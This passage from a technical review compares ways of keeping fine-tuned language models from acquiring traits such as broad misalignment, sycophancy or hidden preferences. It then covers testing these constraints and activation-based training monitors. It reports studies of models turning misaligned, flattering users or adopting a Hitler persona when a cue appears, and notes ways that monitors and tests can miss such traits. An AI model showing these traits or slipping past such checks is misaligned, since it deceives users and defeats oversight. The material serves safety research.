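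At the start of training $p=p_0$, so the KL penalty has zero gradient. The ordinary loss already pushes the model towards the wording of 300 particular answers, and the model can lower this loss by learning to imitate them. Some of the preferred answers in that dataset were also good only in comparison with the rejected ones. If the original model had written the answers itself, $e_y$ would equal $p_0$ on average, so the two gradients would match on average.

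The other experiment used the Gemma model that became sycophantic after training on greatest common divisors. Its training data included requests to confirm an answer, and the user's answer was always correct, so it never had to disagree. After training, it confirmed more false claims about arithmetic and, to a lesser extent, about capital cities and medicine, even when it gave the right answer if asked directly. The alignment data were corrections of false claims about capital cities.

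Gradient projection gave the best combination of maths ability and low sycophancy here, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. The confidence intervals were wide even with six training seeds, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain. Safe LoRA again did poorly. *Selective Generalization* suggests that Safe LoRA's subspace represents what the model learned after pretraining, which includes refusing harmful requests but probably also being more sycophantic.

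### Defences on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues compared methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using 5,400 training examples each of insecure code and of bad legal, medical and security advice. Their KL and activation penalties, described in the first section, use only the fine-tuning data and no alignment data.

Their version of steering adds the evil direction during training, the reverse of the steering that backfired for Drake and Eberstadt. Inoculation prompting similarly uses a system prompt during training that instructs the model to be evil and malicious.

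They also tried adding 5% of ordinary instruction-following examples, either chosen at random or selected by the score

$$s=\frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}$ is the aligned model's loss on an example, $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ keeps very small losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means the misaligned models predict the answer much worse than the aligned model does. They filtered out refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent.

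The table gives percentages, with the first three columns averaged over the four harmful datasets. "Narrow misbehaviour" is the share of misaligned answers to questions like those in the training data. A defence that affects only the broad trait would leave it unchanged. "Altered arithmetic" is the average over three tasks in which operators such as plus and times swap meanings.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misbehaviour | Incoherent general answers | Altered arithmetic, correct | Faroese reading questions, correct |
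|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Steering towards evil | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Random extra data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Selected extra data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

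The selected data gave the best overall result, nearly eliminating broad misalignment without affecting the narrow behaviour or the harmless tasks. The KL penalty contained the trait almost as well and produced far fewer incoherent answers, but it roughly halved the narrow behaviour.

How much the KL penalty weakens the narrow behavior while containing the broad trait depends on the training data. At a strength of 0.03, it cut broad misalignment from training on insecure code from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model still wrote insecure code about as often as before. With medical advice, the same strength cut broad misalignment only from 19.8% to 10.3%. The standard strength of 0.1 cut it to 1.6%, but also reduced bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8%. Insecure code is again easier to separate from the broad trait than openly bad advice is.

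The activation penalty had almost no effect on anything at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It was probably too weak to hold the activations in place, since doing so would likely have hurt the narrow behaviour too. This result is therefore poor evidence against activation constraints in general. BLOCK-EM, which also penalizes activations on the training data, needed strengths in the thousands, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

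Steering interfered with reinforcement learning. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defence but fell to 38.3% with steering at full strength. This may be because the model has to produce good answers during training while the evil direction is active.

Selecting data requires misaligned models to compare with. Once they exist, scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes only about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs. On a 32-billion-parameter model, 5% selected data was less effective than the KL penalty, leaving 4.5% broad misalignment compared with 2.8%. With no defence, the rate was 30.3%. With 50% added data, it fell to 0.3%, and most of the narrow behaviour remained.

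Random extra data worked even though five percent is only 270 examples, about as many as the alignment data that failed to help in mixed training on Qwen3-8B. Variety may matter more than the number of examples, since the extra data covers a wide range of subjects and Azarbal's group also found that a more diverse set of safety examples worked better. The studies also used different models, judges and thresholds.

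Kaczér and colleagues tried the same prompts with answers written by the original model, which should bring mixed training closer to a KL penalty. With 5% of this data, broad misalignment averaged 2.4%, no better than with the random examples, but incoherent answers fell from 18.5% to 12.9%. (The results for this variant in their main 7B table are actually for 20% extra data.)

Most of these figures come from single training runs and 24 test prompts (eight questions in three formats). Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. A defence could therefore lower the overall rate while leaving one of these behaviours largely intact.

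### A small test on sycophancy

*The drift experiment*, a page on an unsigned project wiki, reports a more direct comparison of weight and output constraints. In August 2026 the project trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on 600 school mathematics problems whose solutions were correct but full of flattery. A judge then rated the model's sycophancy from 0 to 10 on 150 prompts unrelated to mathematics.

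| Training | Sycophancy, 0 to 10 | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.81 | 92.5% |
| Same problems without the flattery | 1.68 | 91.0% |
| Flattering solutions, no constraint | 9.20 | 90.0% |
| Project out one weight direction | 9.39 | 90.5% |
| Project out an eight-dimensional weight subspace | 9.22 | 92.0% |
| Gradient constraint | 9.11 | 90.0% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 2.08 | 91.5% |
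| KL penalty, strength 1 | 1.93 | 91.5% |
| KL penalty, strength 10 | 1.91 | 87.5% |

The projection worked as designed, and at the end of training the normalized component of the weight update along the sycophancy direction was only 0.003. The direction was a real feature of the unconstrained update, making up about 10% of its squared size in a typical weight matrix, compared with at most 0.003% for a matched random control.

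*The drift experiment* concludes that the trait is easy to find in the weights and that removing it changes nothing. A more cautious reading is that the projection removed one direction associated with the trait, and training produced the trait through the rest of the update.

The project also tried an "oracle" direction, the difference between the updates from flattering and neutral training. It made up 58% of the flattering update, which is not much more than the 50% expected from two perpendicular updates $U$ and $N$ of equal size, since $U$ then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2$ with $U-N$. Projecting the oracle direction out left sycophancy at 9.27.

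The gradient constraint, A-GEM, follows the gradient-surgery rule from the first section but uses the loss on reference text instead of the safety loss. It changed the gradient on 49 of 76 training steps. The loss on the reference text fell from 2.18 to 1.96, but sycophancy still reached 9.11. Sycophancy reached 9.19 with the rule applied to the weight update instead of the gradient, so the optimizer's rescaling of gradients probably wasn't the main problem.

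Different reference data may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of gradient projection on Gemma. A-GEM protected the next-token loss on neutral text, which a model can predict well whether or not it flatters its users. Azarbal's group used examples of an assistant correcting a user, so their gradient was much more likely to reflect growing sycophancy. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so testing A-GEM with corrections as its reference text would be a useful check.

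The experiment used only one training seed for each method. The original model already solved 92.5% of the maths problems, so it had little left to learn. The differences in maths accuracy are mostly within the noise of a 200-problem test. The experiment therefore can't show whether the KL penalty blocks sycophancy or mainly keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Why might output constraints work better?

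One reason is that an output constraint applies to weight changes anywhere in the network. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL penalty is approximately $\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$, the same expression that Springer and colleagues use to measure harm, with the Fisher matrix $F$ computed on the reference set. The penalty is positive whenever $\Delta$ changes the output probabilities on the reference inputs, whichever layer the change comes from.

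A projection in weight space only requires the weight update $\Delta$ to satisfy $v\cdot\Delta=0$. To first order, fine-tuning changes the model's average sycophancy $s$ by $\nabla s\cdot\Delta$, and the projection makes this zero for every allowed update only if $v$ is parallel to $\nabla s$. A direction taken from finished weight updates, like the oracle direction, need not be parallel to $\nabla s$. The projection also fixes only one number, whereas a KL penalty on 300 answers of 100 tokens each applies to 30,000 probability distributions.

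*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares a penalty on the size of the weight change with a KL penalty as ways to protect facts a model already knows. The size penalty can't give extra protection to facts whose activations overlap with those of the new data, because the size of an update doesn't depend on the activation for any particular fact. The KL penalty suppresses the output errors that the overlap causes, and some of this protection extends to facts outside the reference set because their activations have a similar geometry.

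A model's outputs can also stay close to the original model's while its weights move as far as they would without a constraint. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), an image-generation model's weights changed by about 1.6% with or without a KL penalty, while a penalty on the weights reduced this to 0.6%. The model also learned the new image style best with the KL penalty, out of all the methods tested, though the comparison used only one training seed.

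Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for the best predictor of how much a fine-tuned model forgets. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58% for changes in weights and 52 to 55% for changes in activations. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Both studies measured the loss of skills rather than the gain of a trait like sycophancy, so they only indirectly support using KL penalties against traits.

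A penalty on weight size might even encourage a trait. Kaczér and colleagues cite work finding that broad misalignment can require a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment. If so, a penalty that favours small changes also favours broad misalignment. This would fit Drake and Eberstadt's finding that misalignment from insecure code fell as LoRA rank increased.

The best evidence for this concern comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that large, rank-256 LoRA adapters acquired a hidden preference much more readily when training penalized the size of their weights. With a well-chosen penalty, they acquired it about as strongly as, or more strongly than, rank-8 adapters trained without a penalty.

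In a separate experiment with DPO, raising $\beta$ also strengthened the hidden preference. This suggests that output constraints may fail to contain a trait too, because $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived. But the DPO loss contains no separate KL term, so the result may not apply to the explicit penalties in the other experiments.

An output constraint can also target one trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, use a fixed set of test answers and measure how far their log-probabilities $\ell_\theta$ have moved towards the trait:

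$$\widehat{\delta c}=w\cdot(\ell_\theta-\ell_{\theta_0}).$$

The vector $w$ is estimated before training by comparing the model's behaviour under trait-inducing and neutral system prompts. The penalty applies only when $\widehat{\delta c}$ leaves a narrow range around zero. In models trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, the penalty cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

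Like the failed weight projection, this method constrains a single number, so having only one constraint can't fully explain that failure. This method probably works better because the number comes from the model's behaviour and its gradient depends on every layer. The developer still has to know which trait to measure.

### Does a KL penalty only hold the model in place?

The altered-arithmetic task suggests that a KL penalty can do exactly this. One can work out how much learning the penalty allows for a single token. Suppose the training data always contains a particular token, to which the original model gives probability $p_0$. Minimizing $-\log p+\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)$, and letting the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, gives

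$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}=\frac{1}{\lambda p}.$$

At $\lambda=0.1$, a token that starts at 1% probability can rise to over 99%, but one that starts at one in a billion reaches only 48%. If an answer needs three such unlikely tokens in a row, the model would get it right about one time in nine. The penalty therefore interferes most with tasks whose correct answers have almost no probability under the original model, such as arithmetic in which plus means times. The measured accuracy was almost zero, which is lower than one in nine, so the penalty probably also slowed learning during the single epoch of training.

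The model could still change a great deal on other tasks. The penalty didn't prevent learning on the Faroese questions, where the original model scored zero. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 87.7% with a penalty of strength 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a penalty of strength 1.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly, with a task that required real learning. They had a teacher model solve maths problems under a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, then removed solutions that mentioned the animal. They trained a copy of the same model, without that prompt, on the remaining solutions. They repeated this with five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The KL penalty was at full strength for the first of three epochs, then declined to zero.

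Averaged over the models, maths accuracy rose by 22.2 percentage points with the penalty and 23.0 without it. The probability of naming the teacher's animal as a favourite rose by 0.85 points with the penalty and 3.32 without it. The penalty's effect on maths accuracy varied between models, and it reduced Llama 3 8B's gain by 7.3 points. Much of the average reduction in the trait came from Gemma 3 4B.

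In another experiment, a different teacher model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote its solutions in French. The table shows what Qwen2.5-1.5B learned from these solutions when the questions were in English.

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

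The constant KL penalty largely kept the model from changing, allowing only 30% of the normal gain in maths. Applying it only in the first epoch preserved 91% of the gain and contained the French almost as well. So a KL penalty can contain a trait while the model learns a task, but its timing matters. This agrees with the success of early penalties on refusal directions and with the idea that preventing a change is easier than reversing it.

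The trait figures are averages over training checkpoints, so a trait that emerged late would count for less than in a test of the final model. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment in this way but couldn't produce it reliably enough to test the defence. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that protection against misalignment is fragile, because the broad trait appears after only a little further training without the penalty. An early penalty that works for a French writing style may therefore not be enough for harmful data.

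### Output constraints also depend on their reference set

A KL penalty covers every layer, but only on the inputs where training computes it. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by $a$ and $b$. The task output changes by $a$, the output on a reference prompt by $a+b$, and the output on some other prompt by $b$. The task requires $a=1$. Without a penalty, $b$ stays at zero, so the output on the other prompt doesn't change. A strong penalty on the reference prompt pushes $a+b$ to zero, which makes $b=-1$. This preserves the reference output but changes the output on the other prompt.

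The choice of alignment data also mattered in the Gemma experiment. Only corrections of false answers about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic, while corrections about more distant subjects did not. *Selective Generalization* reports what it calls anecdotal evidence that closeness in meaning between the alignment data and the test questions helped predict whether a method would work. The data that worked also supplied what the training set lacked, which was examples of users getting the arithmetic wrong. A developer who knew to collect those examples would already have identified the flaw in the task data.

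Azarbal's group examined the same problem in a toy task, using mixed data instead of a KL penalty. They taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points according to a rule that depended on a trigger word, then taught it to reverse the colours for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding training examples with one word from another category usually restored the right colours for that word but for few others.

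Examples with five words from one category also protected other categories, but unevenly. Random strings recovered most easily, while words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect. Negative emotions are close in meaning to the words whose colours had changed, so the model may have had trouble learning the new rule for one group without applying it to the other. If so, the contexts most similar to a developer's fine-tuning task would need the most alignment data of their own.

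## How can a constraint be tested beyond the inputs it was built on?

A developer who tests a constraint on more prompts of the same kind as its reference set can put a statistical bound on how often it fails. The bound doesn't extend to other kinds of prompts. Several models that passed standard tests were misaligned in conversations that resembled their training data.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

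A constraint that holds on a sample of inputs might hold there by luck. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked out how many samples make this unlikely. Suppose the average of some loss $\ell$ over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs has to stay below a limit $c$, and training enforces the limit on $N$ samples from $\mathcal{D}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

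$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\ell]\le c+\epsilon\qquad\text{if}\qquad N\ge C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The theorem also covers a limit that every single input must meet. In that case the limit may still fail on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.

The formula gives no usable number for a language model, because $d$ normally grows at least as fast as the number of weights. The theorem also assumes that training enforces the limit. Many of the methods described so far instead add a penalty to the loss, and Chamon and Ribeiro point out that classical guarantees then apply only to the sum of the loss and the penalty, which can be low even when the penalized quantity is above its limit.

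Testing the finished model on fresh prompts gives a more practical bound. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if 300 prompts produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Applying this bound to another population requires an assumption about how the two populations differ. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as common in the new population as in the tested one, the failure rate there is at most $k$ times as high. Suppose requests involving code make up 1 in 1,000 test prompts but 1 in 10 prompts in deployment. Then $k$ is at least 100, so a 1% bound rises to 100% and becomes uninformative. For a kind of prompt that the test never included, there is no finite $k$. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) has the same limit, because it uses one distribution for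 the task and another for the constraint, and defines success only on the distributions that supplied the samples.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

An average can also hide failures within the reference set. If 95 of 100 safety examples don't change and the other five each lose 1 unit of log-probability, the average loss is only 0.05. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit the share of examples that get noticeably worse. For a safety prompt $x_i$ with a safe answer $y_i$, the degradation is

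$$\Delta_i=\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples may have $\Delta_i$ above a threshold $\tau$. A count like this has no useful gradient, so they replace it with an upper bound:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\;1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau)\big)\le\alpha .$$

Their main experiments use $\tau=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$. Each term then simplifies to $\max(0,10\Delta_i)$, so the rule requires the average of $\max(0,\Delta_i)$ to be at most 0.005. The rule still limits an average, but gains on some examples can't cancel losses on others. Meeting it also guarantees the original limit, because if more than 5% of the examples lost over 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005.

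They enforced the rule with a gradient correction much like the gradient surgery described earlier, using 5,000 safe answers from the BeaverTails collection. They first trained each model on those answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. They tested it on 700 harmful prompts from a separate part of BeaverTails.

Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 35.0% of the test prompts before the harmful fine-tune. After fine-tuning on sentiment classification, the rate was 54.6% without the constraint and 34.0% with it. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it was 63.7% without the constraint and 36.0% with it. However, the constrained model's accuracy in mathematics was 26.7%, compared with 63.3% without the constraint and 28.0% before any of this training.

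The test prompts come from the same source as the reference set, so these results are what the theory predicts. They also show that a constraint relative to a starting model preserves that model's faults. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the prompts after the initial safety training, and still did so for 77.6% after constrained fine-tuning on the sentiment task.

Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the method relies on a fixed safety dataset and scores only the likelihood of the answers in it. They suggest scoring the model's own answers instead. That would measure the model's behaviour more directly, but the prompts would still come from the developer's collection.

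### Models that pass the standard questions

Dubiński and colleagues' study of conditional misalignment shows how much a standard test can miss. They examined three mitigations: mixing harmful training data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which uses a system prompt during training that the developer leaves out in deployment.

They tested the models on the eight questions from Betley's group, with and without a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt asking for answers in a code-like template. For models trained on recipes, where only the fish recipes were harmful, they reworded the questions to involve fish or the sea.

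| Mitigation | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% harmful | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Diluting the insecure code largely hid the trait when the cue was absent. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the rates without the cue stayed below the same 0.4% and 2.1%, while the rates with the cue rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. For some questions, the misalignment rate peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell as the share of insecure code increased, so testing only the model trained on the most insecure code could miss a problem in a model trained on less.

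The later training on helpful chats worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues stress that misalignment was ten times as common with the cue as without it, but the rate with the cue was only 0.41%, or about ten of the 2,400 answers they sampled. In the checkpoint they examined in detail, the remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

In a test of inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under a system prompt telling it to be malicious. Harmless system prompts, such as one asking for a direct and honest assistant, later brought out misalignment. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code, so the prompts alone can't explain the result.

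Another experiment mixed 90 examples of answers that fit Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked their name in that format, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation mostly stopped this in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt brought the rate close to 100%, and prompts with the opposite meaning could also trigger the persona. General misalignment changed much less. It was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was restored. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back. This variation makes it hard to predict which cues will trigger the persona.

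Training data closer to the model's own behaviour reduced the problem. GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. When it then answered the eight questions with that prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the other model's reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

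Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the mitigations mainly reduce the general ones. In the comparison by Kaczér's group, the most successful defence was adding selected ordinary data. This is a form of data mixing, so its low rate of broad misalignment needs checking with prompts that resemble the harmful training data. Dubiński's group did not test KL penalties.

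Asking more random questions is an inefficient way to find a conditional trait. Suppose a cue appears in 1 in 1,000 prompts and produces misalignment 22.3% of the time. A tester would need about 13,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one misaligned answer, but only 12 prompts that contain the cue. It is hard to know which cue to use. A developer can start with the format, subject and system prompt of the training data, but may not know which examples in a large dataset are harmful.

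### How easily can the trait be restored?

Another approach is to push a model towards the trait and measure how strongly it resists. Nadaf used this *re-induction test* to find out whether the last of the three weight edits described earlier had removed the persona or only suppressed it. The edit projected the persona directions out of the six matrices that write to the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

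Nadaf then added the leading persona direction back at each of the three layers. The dose was a multiple of a typical activation size, as in the steering used to select BLOCK-EM's latents. Nadaf measured the log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned answers to 75 prompts. The onset was the smallest dose that raised this margin at least 4 nats (natural-log units) above the same model's margin at zero dose. If the edit had removed the trait, the edited model should have needed a larger dose to reach onset, or responded less as the dose increased.

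| Model | Direction added | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, estimated again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | not reached |

The edited model began responding at the same dose as the unedited model, but about 1.21 times as strongly. The doses were spaced 0.075 apart, so the test could have missed a small shift in where the response began. Nadaf also re-estimated the persona directions in the edited model and found about 97% of their squared length inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance.

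These results show that the edit failed, but they don't show that the trait grew back. The edit changed only 6 of the model's 96 writing matrices (two in each of 48 layers), so the other 90, including all of those before layer 18, could still write along the persona directions. Most of the 97% was probably never removed. The injection also supplies the component that the edit was meant to stop the matrices from writing, and the edit didn't change how later layers respond to it. An edit to what a few layers write could hardly pass this test, even if it prevented misalignment in ordinary use.

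The edited model had also never gone through harmful fine-tuning, and Nadaf measured only the margins between fixed answers and did not judge any new ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether an inoculation-style prompt alone could restore the trait. In the main text, the margin crossed the onset threshold, but in the appendix it did not.

The test would be more useful for comparing a model fine-tuned under a constraint with the original than for checking that it resists every push, since Nadaf could also make the original misaligned by injection. Suppose misaligned answers appear once the total component along the persona direction reaches 4. The original has a component of 0, so it needs a push of 4. A constrained model with a component of 3 may pass an ordinary test just as easily, but it needs a push of only 1. A developer should therefore check whether the constrained model is easier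 to push into misalignment than the original.

Another test would compare how quickly the constrained model and the original become misaligned during a few steps of harmful fine-tuning without the constraint. The test doesn't depend on having the right direction, because training can restore the trait by any route. If the constrained model becomes misaligned in fewer steps, the constraint has probably left some of the trait in place.

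### Forecasting behaviour outside the training domain

A constraint can reduce a trait elsewhere by making the model learn less of its training task. The straight-line relationship that Mukherjee and colleagues found between rates in different domains, described earlier, can be used to check for this. Weaker training moves a model down the line, while a constraint that specifically limits the trait's spread should put it below the line.

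For example, suppose the line is $\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})=-0.5+0.6\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}})$. A model that gives unsafe answers 80% of the time in the training domain should give them about 50% of the time in the new one. If a constraint lowers the training rate to 50% and the new rate to 31%, the model is still on the line and has only learned less. If the training rate stays at 80% while the new rate falls to 31%, the constraint has changed how the behaviour generalizes.

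By this measure, the KL penalty that Kaczér's group tested did more than slow learning. Even with a fairly steep slope of 0.8, the fall in narrow misbehaviour would predict about 10% broad misalignment, but the measured rate was 1.6%. The comparison is rough because the rates are averages over four datasets and nobody has fitted a line to those models.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the LoRA rank or weight decay barely affected the slope, with differences of at most 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B. The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They also compared runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers in the training domain. Where those rates were at least 50%, training the last layers gave lower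 rates in other domains in 94.4% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

Forecasts for a model left out of the fit were less precise, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both unsafe advice and sycophancy. For unsafe advice, 7 of 50 forecasts did worse than predicting the held-out model's average rate. The line is therefore a poor way to certify that a rate is below 1%. It is better suited to comparing constrained and unconstrained runs of one model, using a line fitted to that model.

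The judge has to stay the same too. On the same 547,156 answers, the study's own safety judge classified 25.4% as unsafe, while a judge using the rubric from Betley's group classified 4.3% as misaligned. The rates from either judge gave approximately straight lines, but a line fitted to one judge's rates can't be used to forecast the other's.

### Monitoring during training

Judging hundreds of answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of work. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) use activations to decide when to do it. They estimate seven directions in the original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and record how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A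 statistical model then converts the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misalignment and raises an alarm if that rate exceeds 6%.

They fitted this model separately for each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four fine-tuning datasets, and tested it on three other datasets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were above the 6% threshold. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the other 251 (2.0%).

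The monitor's accuracy depended on the choice of directions. Seven directions for features such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of the misaligned checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A single "evil" direction missed only 3.7% but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe checkpoints. In a separate test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the safe answers also moved the activations considerably, but the monitor had a false alarm rate of only 0.9% and missed 6.2% of the misaligned checkpoints.

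The alarm rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, it came before the model crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The monitor also missed about 22% of misaligned checkpoints when models were trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. One version missed every misaligned checkpoint when applied to an unfamiliar 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although refitting it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Even after recalibration, the monitor did not work reliably on models that were misaligned from the start.

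Nghiem and colleagues did not test fine-tunes with constraints. If training holds activations still along a direction that the monitor also reads, the reading may stay near zero while the trait develops elsewhere. A developer would need to fit the monitor on constrained runs too, including some where the constraint failed. The neutral prompts could also miss a trait that appears only with a certain cue, so the developer should take a second set of readings with the training data's format added to the prompts.

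### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn from a company's investment newsletters without picking up their recklessness. The developer estimates a reckless-persona subspace from medical and sports prompts and projects it out at layer 20 during training, but not in deployment. A useful experiment compares four models: the original, an unconstrained fine-tune, the constrained fine-tune, and a fine-tune with a random subspace projected out. Each fine-tune should have at least three training seeds.

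| Test | What to measure | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-task performance | Investment knowledge and writing style the developer wants | The constraint prevented learning |
| Held-out prompt families | Recklessness on whole subjects absent from both the training data and the reference set | The constraint works only near its reference set |
| Prompts resembling the training data | The same questions with and without the newsletters' format, subject or system prompt | A cue brings the trait back |
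| Unconstrained layers | Movement along the trait directions after layer 20, on all test prompts | Later layers rebuild the blocked component |
| Longer training | All the other measurements at several checkpoints, continuing well past the planned stopping point | The trait returns slowly by another route |
| Re-estimated directions | Trait directions estimated again in each fine-tuned model | The constraint blocks an outdated or incomplete set of directions |
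| Matched random control | The same tests after projecting out a random subspace | Any similar restriction would have had the same effect |

The first test should measure performance on the narrow task, because a model that has learned nothing will pass every other test. The score should measure what the developer wants to keep, which Nadaf's adherence score did not. A new set of investment questions with factual answers would work, provided that the original model gets enough of them wrong for its score to improve.

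The held-out families might include relationship advice, home repairs and questions about the model's own goals. The developer should look for recklessness in the answers, since the spillover theorem gives reason to expect some harmless changes on other inputs. Each family needs many different prompts, because repeated answers to one question are not independent. With $m$ answers to each of $q$ questions, and a correlation $r$ between answers to the same question, the effective sample size is

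$$\frac{qm}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers to each of eight questions provide only about as much information as 73 independent answers. One answer to each of 300 different questions would support a much tighter bound. To show with 95% confidence that the rates for ten families are all below 1%, the developer would need about 530 clean answers from each family.

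Suppose the constrained model gives no reckless answers on these families, but answers 12% of questions recklessly when they appear in the newsletters' format. Activations on the formatted questions can help locate the failure. If the persona component has risen at layer 20, the constraint didn't carry over to these inputs. If the component is unchanged at layer 20 but higher at layer 30, the later layers have rebuilt it. If it is unchanged at both layers, the recklessness probably depends on directions that the original estimate missed.

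Re-estimating the directions would help check this last possibility. But estimates also differ between training seeds, so a cosine of 0.8 between the old and new directions would not show that the trait had moved. A better test would be to remove the new direction as well as the original ones in a fresh fine-tune. If recklessness falls further than with the original projection alone, the old subspace was incomplete.

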